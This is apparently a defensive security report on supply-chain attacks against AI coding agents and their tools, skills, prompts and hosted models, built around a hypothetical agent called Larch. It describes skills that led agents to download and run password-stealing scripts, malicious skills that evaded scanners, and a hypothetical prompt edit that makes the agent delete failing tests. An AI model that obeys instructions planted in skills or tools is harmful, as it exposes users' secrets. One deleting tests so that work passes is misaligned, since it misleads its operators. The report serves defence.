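Kraishan also found that servers with silent changes had about three times the odds of a serious scanner finding, and suggests that careless development causes both. But the comparison doesn't adjust for the amount of code, and larger programs give the scanner more chances to find something, including false alarms. A silent change is therefore a reason to look at a server again, but only weak evidence that something is wrong with it.

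The scanner found no tool descriptions with openly malicious instructions. It could have missed disguised ones, and it examined the code only once, so a server could have added such instructions later.

### AIR's swapped web page

The security firm AIR tested whether it could change a skill's behaviour after people had installed it. According to The Hacker News, AIR wrote a skill supposedly for building web pages with Stitch, a Google design tool. The skill contained nothing harmful. It told the agent to install software by following the instructions at a web address that AIR owned, which at first led to Google's genuine documentation.

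AIR then made the skill look trustworthy. It proposed adding the skill to a GitHub collection of 156 others, and somebody accepted the proposal a few days later. The collection had about 36,000 stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like, so AIR's skill looked popular too. Every scanner AIR tried, including those from Cisco and NVIDIA, rated the skill safe. AIR also advertised the skill on Instagram to marketers, salespeople and designers.

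Once enough people had installed the skill, AIR replaced the page with instructions for agents to download and run a script. The script only sent AIR the user's email address. AIR says it reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on company accounts. Nobody has confirmed that figure, and AIR had a reason to make the danger look large because it was launching a managed marketplace for skills. The method doesn't depend on the figure, because the scanners examined only the files in the skill and couldn't have detected a later change to a page outside it.

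Some publishers have used the same technique to make money. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a financial advice skill on ClawHub, a marketplace for the agent OpenClaw. Each time someone used the skill, it fetched a list of about 60 products from its publisher's website and instructed the agent to recommend them through links that credited the publisher. The publisher could change the recommendations at any time, and users would have taken them for the agent's own advice.

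### A rug pull on skills.sh

Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes a real rug pull on skills.sh, a public directory of skills run by Vercel. An attacker copied the skills of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, and published them under a nearly identical name. The copies were unchanged when they appeared in the directory on 5 July 2026. On 11 July the attacker added instructions that made agents download and run a program that steals passwords and keys.

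The main file of each skill still described a legitimate task. The malicious instructions were in a separate setup guide, which agents opened only if they needed to install or start Paperclip. Several skills also referred agents to other skills, so a skill with no malicious text of its own could lead an agent to the guide.

The skills stayed up for three weeks after the change. Vercel and GitHub removed them within 12 hours of hearing from Zenity. By then skills.sh had counted more than 1.7 million installations across the group. This isn't a count of victims, because one user could account for many installations and an agent might never have opened the setup guide.

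During those weeks the same attacker also published two malicious packages on PyPI. Researchers spotted one in under two hours and the other within an hour. Two packages are too few for a reliable comparison, but the faster detection suggests that defenders were watching PyPI much more closely than the skills directory.

A user who had installed the skills before 11 July and pinned that version would have avoided the new instructions, but pinning would not have helped anyone who first installed the skills later.

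### Scanners and curated collections

Three weeks before AIR published its results, Trail of Bits' *The sorry state of skill distribution* reported a test of scanners meant to catch malicious skills. The company built four such skills and got past ClawHub's detector, Cisco's scanner and all three scanners used by skills.sh. Three of them took less than an hour in total to devise and build. Some hid the harmful part where the scanners didn't check properly, and one included an innocent-sounding explanation that got it past the AI models doing the review.

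Attackers can test a skill against a public scanner as often as they like before publishing it. If a scanner caught 90% of attempts, and each attempt were independent, an attacker would have an 88% chance of getting at least one of 20 past it. In practice the chance could be higher, because the attacker can learn from each failure.

A stricter scanner would also block more genuine skills. Trail of Bits found that Anthropic's official skills for Microsoft Office files include a script that changes how another program runs, using a technique common in malware. The script probably needs to do this because of restrictions on Anthropic's servers. Cisco's scanner accepted the script's explanation, just as it had accepted the false one in the malicious skill.

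Trail of Bits concludes that no amount of scanning can reliably detect malicious skills. Four skills built to evade scanners are good evidence for that, but they don't show how many ordinary malicious skills the scanners catch. Scanning can still be useful for removing careless attacks.

For agents that handle anything sensitive, Trail of Bits recommends that companies avoid public marketplaces and keep their own curated collections, with pinned versions from known sources and limits on who can add or update a skill. This would have protected a company from the fake Paperclip skills if its reviewers had noticed the imitation name. It might not have stopped AIR, whose skill passed review and entered a popular collection. A reviewer has to follow the links in a skill as well as read its files, and should save a copy of each linked page in the skill so that nobody else can change it.

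### Pinned hashes

Larch can pin a tool's definition by saving its hash when the operator approves it, then block the tool if a later definition doesn't match. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* similarly raises a "drift alert" if a tool's input format no longer matches the stored one. Kraishan recommends also pinning the server's host, so that a move to another address requires new approval.

Pinning takes few resources, but it catches every change to the pinned text, including corrected spelling mistakes, so somebody has to review the alerts. If Larch used 20 servers that changed as often as those in Bharti's study, it would see roughly nine changes to their registry entries a month, from only two or three of the servers. One operator could manage that number. Bharti advises registry auditors to recheck a description whenever its hash changes and to review the whole registry periodically.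 Focusing on the 5% of servers that had changed most in the past would have caught about a tenth of those that later changed their descriptions, partly because many of the changes came from new servers.

Hashing a tool's definition doesn't detect changes to its code. If the tool runs on the user's computer, Larch can pin the code too. But it can't hash a program on another company's server, and that company could change the program while still sending the approved definition.

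### ETDI's signed definitions

Bhatt and colleagues propose an extension to MCP called the Enhanced Tool Definition Interface, or ETDI. The provider signs each tool definition, which contains a version number and the permissions the tool needs. Larch checks the signature, then compares the definition with the one the user approved. If the version is newer, or the content has changed under the same version number, Larch asks the user to approve it again. If the version is older, Larch follows the operator's policy on whether to allow it.

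Unlike a pinned hash, the signature lets Larch recognise the provider the first time it sees a tool. An impostor could copy the search tool's name and description but couldn't sign them with the bug-tracker company's key.

ETDI does less to stop a provider that turns malicious. Bhatt and colleagues require a new signed version after any change in what a tool does, but a dishonest provider can ignore the rule. They therefore suggest including a hash of the tool's API contract, a document that specifies which requests the tool accepts and what it returns. The hash would reveal a new kind of request, but not necessarily the change to Daily Wallpaper, which could accept the same requests and return the same pictures while uploading the user's files. To prevent that, the user's computer would have to enforce the tool's permissions and keep it out of the documents folder.

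Renewed consent also works only if users read what they approve. If Larch asks about every minor update, many will probably click yes out of habit. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and they also acknowledge that ETDI needs broad adoption to be useful. More than a year after their proposal, MCP's standard definition still has no signature field, although the charter of MCP's security group includes server identity in the group's scope.

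### ProbeID's behavioural checks

*ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) identifies a tool by its responses to test requests. When the operator approves the tool, ProbeID sends it up to 512 requests and stores the responses. Before Larch uses the tool, ProbeID repeats a random selection of those requests and compares the new responses with the stored ones, ignoring details such as timestamps that change every time. It scores each comparison from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different) and averages the scores.

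If several tools claim to be the approved one, ProbeID selects the tool with the lowest average. It selects none if even the lowest average is too high or if the two lowest are too close together. The selection of test requests has to stay secret, because otherwise a malicious tool could answer those requests correctly and return false answers to all others.

The number of requests needed depends mainly on γ, the gap between the genuine tool's expected score and that of the most similar impostor. With n legitimate tools, k impostors and an acceptable error rate of δ, Chen and colleagues prove that m requests are enough if

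m > (2/γ²) × ln(2(n + k)/δ)

where ln is the natural logarithm. With ten candidates and a 5% error rate, 2 × 10/0.05 is 400, and ln 400 is about 5.99. If γ is 0.5, then 2/γ² is 8, and 8 × 5.99 is 47.9, so ProbeID needs 48 requests for each candidate. If γ is only 0.2, then 2/γ² is 50 and it needs 300.

The formula comes from bounding how far each measured average is from its true value. If every error is smaller than half the gap, the genuine tool must have the lowest average. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of a larger error to 2e^(−mγ²/2) for each tool. With 48 requests and a gap of 0.5, this is 2e^(−6), or about 0.5%. With ten tools, the chance of at least one such error is at most ten times that, or about 5%.

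Adding impostors therefore barely increases the number of requests needed. Twenty candidates would need 54 requests each, compared with 48 each for ten. A subtle impostor is much harder to identify. If γ is 0.05, as it could be for a tool that gives a false answer to one request in twenty, the formula requires about 4,800 requests. When Chen and colleagues tested single replaced tools with altered answers to one request in twenty, 14 of 22 passed even when ProbeID used every stored request.

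The formula also assumes that the genuine tool is among the candidates and that each response is independent of earlier requests. When a company changes its only search tool, the genuine version no longer exists, so ProbeID can only check whether the replacement's average is low enough. This check is much like the tests researchers use to determine which model is behind an online service.

### Results on real tools and in an agent

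Chen and colleagues repeated the same requests to 59 tools on 16 published MCP servers over eleven weeks, keeping the servers' versions fixed. Seven tools changed their responses. Three were weather tools with legitimate new content. One recommended pages from Amazon's cloud documentation, and its recommendations gradually changed until none of its responses matched the original ones. The other three changed after a reinstallation because a package they relied on wasn't pinned. These changes aren't evidence of malice, but they show that a fixed version number doesn't guarantee fixed behaviour, and that ProbeID would sometimes block a harmless change until somebody recorded new reference responses.

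In another experiment, Chen and colleagues had an agent carry out 16 tasks using servers whose tools they had replaced with versions that gave wrong answers. The agent received at least one wrong answer in 15 of the tasks without ProbeID and in 9 with it. Among the calls they could check, the share of wrong answers fell from 6.3% to 1.7%. The benchmark's measure of success was 100% in both cases, so an operator relying on it wouldn't have noticed the wrong answers.

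The remaining wrong answers came from two tools whose test requests never triggered the altered behaviour. One tool worked on data that a user had to create first, but its test requests asked about data that didn't exist. Sixteen tasks are a small sample, but the same problem would affect any tool whose important behaviour depends on what the user did earlier.

Testing a tool also means running it, so a request that deletes a bug report would actually delete one. ProbeID therefore needs read-only requests or a separate copy of the system to test on. Repeating all 512 requests can take minutes if the tool is slow.

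### Harm that leaves the answers unchanged

ProbeID can't detect a tool that gives the right answers while secretly doing something else. The bug-tracker company could return exactly the reports Larch asked for while passing every search to a competitor. The distance between the old and new responses would be zero, however many requests ProbeID sent.

| What changes | Pinned hash | ETDI | ProbeID |
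|---|---|---|---|
| The tool's description | Detects it | Detects it and asks for consent again | Misses it unless the answers also change |
| Code on a remote server, with different answers | Misses it | Detects it only if the signed definition changes | Detects it if the test requests trigger the change |
| Code on a remote server, with the same answers | Misses it | Detects it only if the signed definition changes | Misses it |
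| A web page that a skill links to | Misses it unless the skill contains a saved copy | Not designed for skills | Not designed for skills |

For skills and tools on the user's own computer, Unit 42 recommends watching for network connections that the documentation doesn't mention. This could expose Daily Wallpaper sending files to an unfamiliar address, but not the bug-tracker company, because Larch is supposed to send its searches there and can't see where they go next.

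The operator can still limit what Larch sends. The Model Context Protocol documentation recommends showing users a tool's inputs before each call, but few people would read every search. A more practical rule would allow only short search phrases and block anything that looks like source code or a password. The company could still misuse the phrases, but it would never receive the rest of the user's files.

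## Prompt and configuration changes, staged release and rollback

Larch's operator writes the system prompt, so an outside company can't change it as it can a tool. But the operator's own engineers can change it within minutes. Suppose the prompt tells Larch to find out why a test fails and fix the cause. An engineer who wants faster results rewrites this to say that Larch must make every test pass before finishing. Larch can now comply by deleting the failing test, and it may start doing so for every user that afternoon.

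A change to code faces more checks than an equally large change to a prompt. A compiler rejects invalid code, and automated tests compare each function's results with known answers. Prompts have no comparable checks, and two versions that look equivalent to a reviewer can affect a model differently. Anthropic's instruction to keep Claude Code's answers short passed several weeks of testing before users noticed the harm. Settings can matter as much as prompts, since a single word in a file may determine whether Larch asks permission before it runs a command.

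### Grok's system prompt

On 14 May 2025 Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, began inserting the false claim of a "white genocide" in South Africa into answers about unrelated subjects. According to xAI's statement in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, someone had edited the system prompt early that morning without authorisation, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Grok later questioned how many Jews died in the Holocaust, and *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* reports that xAI blamed the same edit. If xAI was right, an instruction about one subject also changed Grok's answers about another.

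It was the second such case in three months. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that Grok had briefly censored some sources in February. According to The Decoder, xAI attributed that change to a former OpenAI employee.

xAI already had a review process for prompt changes in May, and whoever made the edit got around it. heise's *Manipulation of the system prompt* notes that the company didn't explain how, or why the edit went unnoticed at first. The review evidently relied on people following it, because Grok's servers accepted a prompt that nobody had reviewed.

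xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, to add checks so that employees couldn't change them without review, and to set up a monitoring team that works around the clock. It did start publishing the prompts, though a published copy doesn't prove that Grok is running the same text. Outsiders can't inspect the other two remedies, but they did badly in their first public test. In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic replies and praised Hitler. xAI's apology said that an update to the code around the model had brought back a set of discarded instructions, which stayed active for 16 hours. A reviewer who looked only at edits to the prompt file could have missed this, because the change was in the code that assembles the prompt. Larch's operator should therefore review and sign the assembled text that the model receives, apart from details such as the date that differ between conversations.

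### CrowdStrike's content file

A mistake in a settings file can do more damage than a malicious change. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty settings file for its Falcon sensor, a program that monitors customers' computers for signs of attack. The file crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks.

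CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two routes for updates. CrowdStrike ran automated and manual tests on new versions of the sensor, including its machine learning models, then released them to its own staff, then to early adopters and finally to everyone. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. The second route was for content files, which tell the sensor what behaviour to look for and have to change quickly as attackers change their methods. CrowdStrike ran these files through an automated checker and then sent them to customers without a staged rollout, including customers who had chosen to stay behind on the sensor.

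CrowdStrike later found that the new file required the sensor to examine a 21st value, but the sensor supplied only 20. The sensor therefore read memory it shouldn't have, which crashed Windows. Earlier files had accepted anything in the 21st position, which hid the fault. A bug in the checker let the new file pass. CrowdStrike also says it trusted the file partly because similar ones had worked before.

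CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but that didn't repair computers that had already crashed, and customers had to fix many of them by hand. If it had sent the file to 1% of the 8.5 million affected computers first and stopped the release when they crashed, only about 85,000 would have failed. CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024), published 18 days after the outage, lists extra deployment layers and acceptance checks for content files as completed work.

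### One process for prompts, tools and weights

Like Larch's operator, many AI operators use a slow route for weights and a quick one for prompts. Larch's operator could remove this difference by sending every change through one process.

1. Engineers combine the weights, system prompt, tool definitions, settings and rules file into a bundle with a single version number, and list the hash of each part.
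2. The engineer who made the change and a second person both sign the list, each with their own key. Larch's servers refuse any bundle that lacks either signature.
3. A test program runs the new bundle and the previous one on the same tasks, including tasks that earlier updates got wrong.
4. The operator's own staff use the bundle first, followed by 1% of users, then 10%, then everyone.
5. At each stage, a program compares errors and complaints with their usual level, and halts the release without waiting for anyone's permission if they rise too far.
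6. The previous bundle stays loaded on spare servers so that the operator can switch back quickly.

Bundling matters because the parts affect one another. A prompt that works well with one set of weights may produce overly cautious or wordy responses with the next. If three versions of the weights, four prompts and five sets of tools are in use at once, there can be 60 combinations, and the operator will probably have tested only a few. If a tool runs on another company's server, the bundle can keep its definition from changing, but not its code.

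The second step differs from xAI's process because the servers enforce it. It can still fail if someone can switch off the rule, as happened at LiteLLM, so changing the rule should also require signatures from other people. The operator also needs a way to make emergency edits. These could go through a shorter set of tests and expire after a day unless the usual reviewers approve them, but two people should still sign each one.

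The automatic halt can detect smaller increases in the error rate when the first group is larger. Suppose 2% of Larch's sessions normally end in an error. In 10,000 sessions the operator would expect 200 errors, and chance would typically move that number up or down by about 14, the square root of 10,000 × 0.02 × 0.98. If the program halts the release at 242 errors, three times that variation above normal, it will almost always catch a rise to 3% (about 300 errors) but usually miss a rise to 2.1% (about 210). With a million sessions, the same rule would set the limit at 20,420 errors, and a rise to 2.1% would trigger a halt by producing about 21,000.

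A lower limit would detect smaller changes but also cause more false alarms. Even with the limit at three times the usual variation, a program that checked 50 such measures every hour would halt a harmless release once or twice a day by chance. Engineers who see that many false alarms will probably start overriding them.

### Rolling back without helping an attacker

Rollback conflicts with the protection against forced downgrades, because after a bad release the operator wants Larch to accept an older version. The operator can resolve this by signing an exception for one older bundle, which in TUF means offering that bundle on a new, higher-numbered list. Suppose list 112 offers bundle 41, which turns out to delete tests. The operator then signs list 113, which offers bundle 40 again. Larch accepts list 113 but still rejects list 109, which offered bundle 38 with its known security flaw,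 if an attacker replays it.

The people who hold the offline keys may be asleep when the operator needs them. They could sign list 113 on the same day as list 112 and set it to expire two weeks later. An engineer on night duty could then release it without access to the targets keys. A thief who stole list 113 could at worst move users back one version, and would need the snapshot and timestamp keys to do it. If nobody needs list 113, the next ordinary list is number 114.

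Some versions should never be restored. If bundle 41 also fixed a security flaw, returning to bundle 40 would reopen it. The operator can reduce this problem by shipping security fixes separately from behaviour changes, so that it can withdraw a behaviour change and keep the fix. It should also keep a signed record of bundles with serious flaws and have Larch reject them even if a list includes one.

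Operators need practice at rolling back updates as well as permission to do it. OpenAI took about a day to restore its old weights in April 2025, and CrowdStrike included rollback testing in the improvements it promised after its outage.

### What a small first group misses

The CrowdStrike fault would have shown up on the first few computers, but rarer faults can go unnoticed in a staged release. Suppose a fault appears once in a million sessions and the first group has 100,000 sessions. The chance that every session avoids the fault is 0.999999^100,000, or about 90.5%, which leaves only about a 9.5% chance of seeing it. To raise that to 95%, the operator would need about three million sessions. If Larch has ten million sessions a day after full release, the same fault will appear about ten times a day.

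Someone also has to notice the fault. One deleted folder in 100,000 sessions won't visibly change the error rate, and the user may assume it was their own mistake. Other faults depend on the size of the release. OpenAI's telemetry service, for example, had caused no trouble on a small group of machines. Expanding a release in steps gives the operator a chance to see such a problem before it affects everyone.

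An attacker can choose a trigger that the first group will never set off. If Larch writes insecure login code only for a certain defence contractor, and the operator picks 1% of its corporate customers at random for the first group, the contractor has a 99% chance of being left out. Even if it is included, insecure code that runs normally won't count as an error. Extending the trial from two days to two weeks would help with many accidental faults, but an attacker who uses a date as the trigger and knows the schedule can pick a later date.

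### Waiting before installing other people's updates

Larch's operator also receives package updates and can set a waiting period, or cooldown, before installing them. OpenAI was introducing a similar minimum package age when the TanStack malware arrived. Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing package updates, now waits three days by default, except for security updates, according to GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026).

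The case for waiting is that defenders usually find malicious packages quickly. Nesbitt (2026), in *package managers need to cool down*, cites engineer William Woodruff's analysis of ten attacks, eight of which lasted less than a week. In August 2025, an attack on Nx, a JavaScript build tool, lasted four or five hours and, according to Schneider's *Dependency cooldowns*, stole secrets from thousands of developers. A scanner flagged the first malicious agent-framework release in 22 minutes. Any of the usual waiting periods would have kept these last two attacks out.

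Woodruff's ten cases include only discovered attacks, so they probably understate how long attacks last. A week's wait would not have helped against SolarWinds, whose altered updates went unnoticed for about nine months, or against the fake Paperclip skills, which stayed up for three weeks after they turned malicious.

Few projects delayed dependency updates before Dependabot made a waiting period the default. Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects*, studied 1,462 popular projects that used the tool and found that 135 had turned on a waiting period in its first ten months. Most used a simple seven-day delay, and very few set different delays for large and small updates. Warnings from automated security checkers prompted many of these projects to add the delay. People mostly seem to accept what their tools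 suggest, which is a good reason to make waiting the default.

Paterson, in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, objects that waiting works only because other people install the malware first and get hacked. This is partly right, but scanners like the one that caught agent-framework can work without anyone being hacked. Paterson would rather have the registry hold back every new release for a few days while scanners and volunteers examine it. Debian, a version of Linux, similarly holds packages for 2 to 10 days before moving them from its unstable version to its testing version. A registry delay would also protect someone who installs a package by hand and forgets that the waiting period applies only to the project's own tools. It would need an exception for urgent fixes, and someone at the registry would have to decide which fixes qualify.

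Waiting periods for whole programs tend to be much shorter. Nesbitt reports that VS Code, a popular code editor, delays automatic updates to its add-ons by two hours and exempts trusted publishers such as Microsoft, GitHub and OpenAI. Many coding assistants are VS Code add-ons. The exemption is safe only if attackers don't take over a trusted publisher, and the agent-framework malware reached users through such a takeover.

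### PHP's emergency fixes

Delaying an update can be dangerous when attackers already know about the flaw it fixes. In August 2026 researchers found two critical flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, in PHP, a programming language that about 70% of websites use. Together they could let an attacker run programs on a web server without logging in. The PHP Foundation planned to release the fixes on 21 October, but *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* (Poireault, 2026) reports that someone leaked details on a public forum the day before. Amazon later found an attempted attack from 17 October. Cloudflare saw thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the release, tens of thousands in the first 45 minutes after it, and eventually millions.

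Most of these attempts appear to have failed. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* found no widespread exploitation by 26 October. A researcher had recorded 35 successful break-ins, but only on decoy servers with a setup that made the attack easier. One explanation is that the attack needs several requests to reach the same slot in a server's memory, which is difficult when other visitors are using the site.

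Some attackers did succeed. On 25 October, the security company Dream found traces of a campaign that had taken full control of 25 servers, some of them in a network with links to the US government, according to a Dream report quoted in *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026). *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) puts the count at 24 firewalls in four countries. An organisation that waited seven days to apply the PHP fix would have stayed exposed until 28 October, three days after Dream's discovery.

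Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether the industry overreacted. Some governments and universities took whole websites offline, which in hindsight looks excessive for many of them. Installing the fix immediately still seems right, because nobody knew on 21 October how hard the attack would be in practice. Trail of Bits has since built an unpublished version of the attack that its chief executive says works on standard servers under load.

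Speed also depends on record-keeping. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes operators who spent the day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the new version and how to tell whether it had installed. An up-to-date bill of materials would have shown them within minutes whether they ran PHP.

Larch's operator could reasonably wait about a week before installing routine package updates and install security fixes the same day. Skipping the wait should require a warning from someone other than the package's publisher, since otherwise an attacker could describe malware as an urgent fix. Hex, the package manager for the Elixir language, does roughly this by lifting the wait when the installed version has a published security warning. The operator should still send an urgent fix to a small group first, even if only for half an hour.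 CrowdStrike skipped staging for its content files to release them faster, and half an hour would have been enough to reveal the crash.

### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

European law will soon require much of this for products sold in the EU that contain software. The Cyber Resilience Act, as adopted in 2024, covers programs such as Larch's that run on users' machines, along with any remote service from the same company that the program needs to work. The model in the operator's data centre would therefore probably be covered. A chatbot that people use only through a website generally falls outside the Act.

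Manufacturers will have to fix vulnerabilities without delay and distribute security updates securely and, in most cases, free of charge. They must ship security updates separately from new features where technically feasible. Products should install security updates automatically by default where appropriate, but users must be able to opt out or postpone them. Support must normally last at least five years, and each security update must stay available for at least ten. Old files with valid signatures will therefore be easy to find for a long time, which makes protection against forced downgrades more important.

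These duties apply from 11 December 2027, but the reporting duties started earlier, on 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days after a fix is available. The Act doesn't mention system prompts, but if the operator edits Larch's prompt to stop it from obeying instructions hidden in a bug report, that could reasonably count as a security update.

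## Checking which model is actually running

Larch's users can check the signature on every program they download, but they never download the model. They send requests to a server and get text back. The operator's servers can reject weights without a valid signature, but users can't see whether the servers do this.

The operator can face the same problem. Suppose it pays a hosting company to run an openly available model for Larch's simpler tasks. The company could save money by running a smaller model or a quantised copy while charging for the full one. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) notes that a company might also substitute a model without meaning to cheat, for instance by sending requests to a different version when the usual one is overloaded. Only two of the nine such companies studied in *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024)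 disclosed any optimisation that changes a model's answers.

A customer can ask the server's hardware for signed evidence of what it is running, or compare the server's answers with those of a trusted copy of the model.

### Signed evidence from the hardware

Some processors can run software in a sealed-off area called a trusted execution environment. The processor encrypts this area's memory so that the machine's owner can't read it. It can also produce an attestation, a signed report of the software that the machine started. If the hosting company offered this, Larch's request would go roughly as follows.

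1. As the server starts, the hardware hashes each piece of software and stores the hashes, known as measurements, in its own registers.
2. Larch's program sends the server a random number. The processor signs a report containing the measurements, the random number and a public key. The matching private key stays inside the sealed-off area, and the random number prevents the company from reusing an old report.
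3. Larch's program checks the signature, using certificates that lead back to the chip's manufacturer, and compares the measurements with a published list.
4. If they match, Larch's program encrypts the request with the public key and sends it.

Without the encryption in step 4, the company could show Larch a report from an honest machine and then send the request to a different one.

The GPUs that run the model also need their own attestations. An NVIDIA GPU derives its signing key from a secret built into the chip and from measurements of its firmware, according to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025). *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system in which the customer verifies the processor's and GPU's reports together, and the GPU releases its encryption keys only after the checks succeed. The performance loss seems modest. When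 Cai and colleagues ran a small Llama model on one GPU, these protections reduced its output by about 3% with 64 simultaneous requests and by 15% with one request at a time.

Start-up measurements identify the software, but the server may load the weights later. In the *Attestable Audit* (2026) design, the measured program hashes the weights as it loads them and adds the hash to the report. Customers can read the program's source code, so they can trust the hash even if the weights are secret.

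They also need to know which hash to expect. The developer of an open model can publish one, but it won't match a quantised copy. For a secret model like Larch's, the hash can show only that the weights match yesterday's or those an outside auditor tested.

*Verifiable and Confidential DNN Inference on Low-End Edge Devices* (2026) points out that ordinary attestation doesn't show what a machine computes after it starts. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) therefore proposes issuing a signed statement with each answer that ties the answer to the weights, the system prompt and the user's input.

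### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple announced a large system of this kind in 2024 for requests too demanding for an iPhone, iPad or Mac. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, its servers run only code that Apple has signed, and the model files have the same protection against tampering as the code. Apple publishes the measurements of every release in a transparency log. The user's device encrypts each request so that only servers whose measurements match a logged release can read it. The machines that pass the request along can't decrypt it.

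Apple therefore can't secretly run a special version of the software for one user. But it allows itself up to 90 days to publish the software behind a log entry. Until then, outside researchers may have only the hash of a release that is already handling requests.

Apple designed the system mainly to protect privacy. The servers have no remote login and no general-purpose logging, and they delete each request after answering it. The software log may not be enough to prove exactly which model gave an answer. According to ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' documents, Apple's security guide has a section on settings and other assets that servers can receive while running.

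Attestation also can't show whether someone tampered with a chip before it reached the data centre. Apple takes detailed images of each server's components before sealing it, and an outside observer monitors the checks on arrival. Apple's *Management's Report of Its Assertions on the Effectiveness of Its Controls* (2026) includes Ernst & Young's examination of Apple's claims about how it prepares these servers. Users have to rely on such inspections because their devices can't repeat them.

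In 2026 Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres, which use Intel processors, NVIDIA GPUs and Google's own security chip. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, any component that could leak user data must have attestations that rely on at least two independent vendors. Apple also keeps a tamper-evident list of every machine involved. Some protections were not ready at the start, and Apple planned to add them during a summer preview. Tinfoil offers a comparable service on NVIDIA GPUs. It publishes its source code and records its builds in Sigstore's transparency log.

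Attestation protects customers only if they check it properly, and many find this difficult. VentureBeat cites a survey by the research firm IDC and an industry group in which 84% of respondents reported problems validating attestations.

### Attacks on trusted hardware

Attestation lets customers rely on the chip's manufacturer instead of the hosting company, but the hosting company still has physical access to the machine.

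In October 2025, researchers announced TEE.fail, an attack that uses a device placed between the processor and its memory to extract secrets from encrypted data. It works against recent Intel and AMD server processors. SecurityWeek reports that it also defeats attestation of NVIDIA GPUs, which depends on the processor's protections. Two earlier attacks of this kind worked only with an older type of memory. Intel acknowledges that those attacks could be used against the keys that sign attestations. Anyone who obtained such a key could sign false attestations.

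Intel states in *TEE.fail* (2025) that physical attacks like this are outside the scope of its protections. AMD gives the same reason for not planning a fix in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). However, AMD has sometimes done more than its stated scope requires. For example, it issued fixes as an extra precaution for another attack that needs physical access, described in *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*.

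The vendors' position makes sense for a customer worried about remote hackers, but is less reassuring for one who suspects the hosting company. A hosting company probably won't tamper with its processors to save a little money on each request, but a government might do so to get a particular customer's source code. Apple's second vendor and list of machines make such an attack harder. Apple also hides users' identities from the machines that route requests, so an attacker who controls one server can't easily direct a chosen person's requests to it.

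Some attacks need no physical access. In April 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed Fabricked, a flaw that allowed a malicious cloud company to read protected memory on AMD servers. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* reports that the company could also forge attestations and that the attack worked every time. AMD accepted the finding, and its *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) lists fixes from late 2025 for its main server processors, along with the minimum firmware versions to look for in an attestation. Larch's program should refuse to send data to a server with older firmware, even if the rest of the attestation matches.

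A host may also learn secrets by observing which parts of memory a program uses. *OTRO* (2026) describes an attack called TDXRay, which recovered users' prompts from Intel-based servers while the memory stayed encrypted. The tokenizer looks up each piece of text in a table, and the pattern of lookups reveals the text. The recovered prompts were more than 90% similar to the originals. AMD's notice about the same research, *TDXRay*, describes these techniques as already known and outside the scope of AMD's protections. The attack wouldn't help a company swap the model, but it could expose the source code that Larch sends.

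### Model Equality Testing

If the hosting company offers no attestation, Larch's operator can still test the answers. Gao and colleagues start from the null hypothesis that, for each prompt x in a chosen set, the service gives every possible answer y with the same probability as the reference model:

P(y | x) = Q(y | x)

where P is the reference model and Q is the service. The auditor collects answers from both and measures how far apart the two groups are, using a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). The version that worked best counts how many positions in two answers contain the same token. It then calculates

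MMD = A + B − 2C

where A is the average number of matches between two reference answers, B is the average between two answers from the service, and C is the average between one of each.

Suppose the reference model answers "the red car" and "the red bus", while the service answers "the old car" and "the old bus". The two reference answers match in two positions, so A is 2. The two service answers also match in two positions, so B is 2. The four mixed pairs have 2, 1, 1 and 2 matches, so their average, C, is 1.5. The MMD is A + B − 2C, which is 2 + 2 − 3, or 1. If the mixed pairs had also averaged 2 matches, the MMD would have been 0.

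Even two samples from the same model will differ somewhat, so the auditor draws many pairs of samples from the reference model to see how large the MMD gets by chance. The auditor rejects the null hypothesis if the service's MMD is larger than 95% of the MMDs from those pairs.

In their main experiments, Gao and colleagues collected 250 answers from each of the two models being compared, using 25 prompts with an average of 10 answers per prompt. The test's median power, the chance of detecting a real difference, was 77.4% across quantised and watermarked models. It was much weaker at detecting a change from 32-bit to 16-bit weights. In a harder version that compared characters instead of tokens, the test always detected a swap between unrelated models, but detected swaps between some closely related Llama models only about 75% of the time.

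They then tested 31 services that offered Llama models in the summer of 2024, for less than $1 per audit. Eleven gave answers that differed detectably from those of Meta's published weights. One of Perplexity's services was about as far from the Llama model it offered as that model was from GPT-3.5 Turbo. Percy Liang, one of the three researchers, co-founded Together AI, whose services all passed. The researchers disclose this and say none of the companies saw the results before publication.

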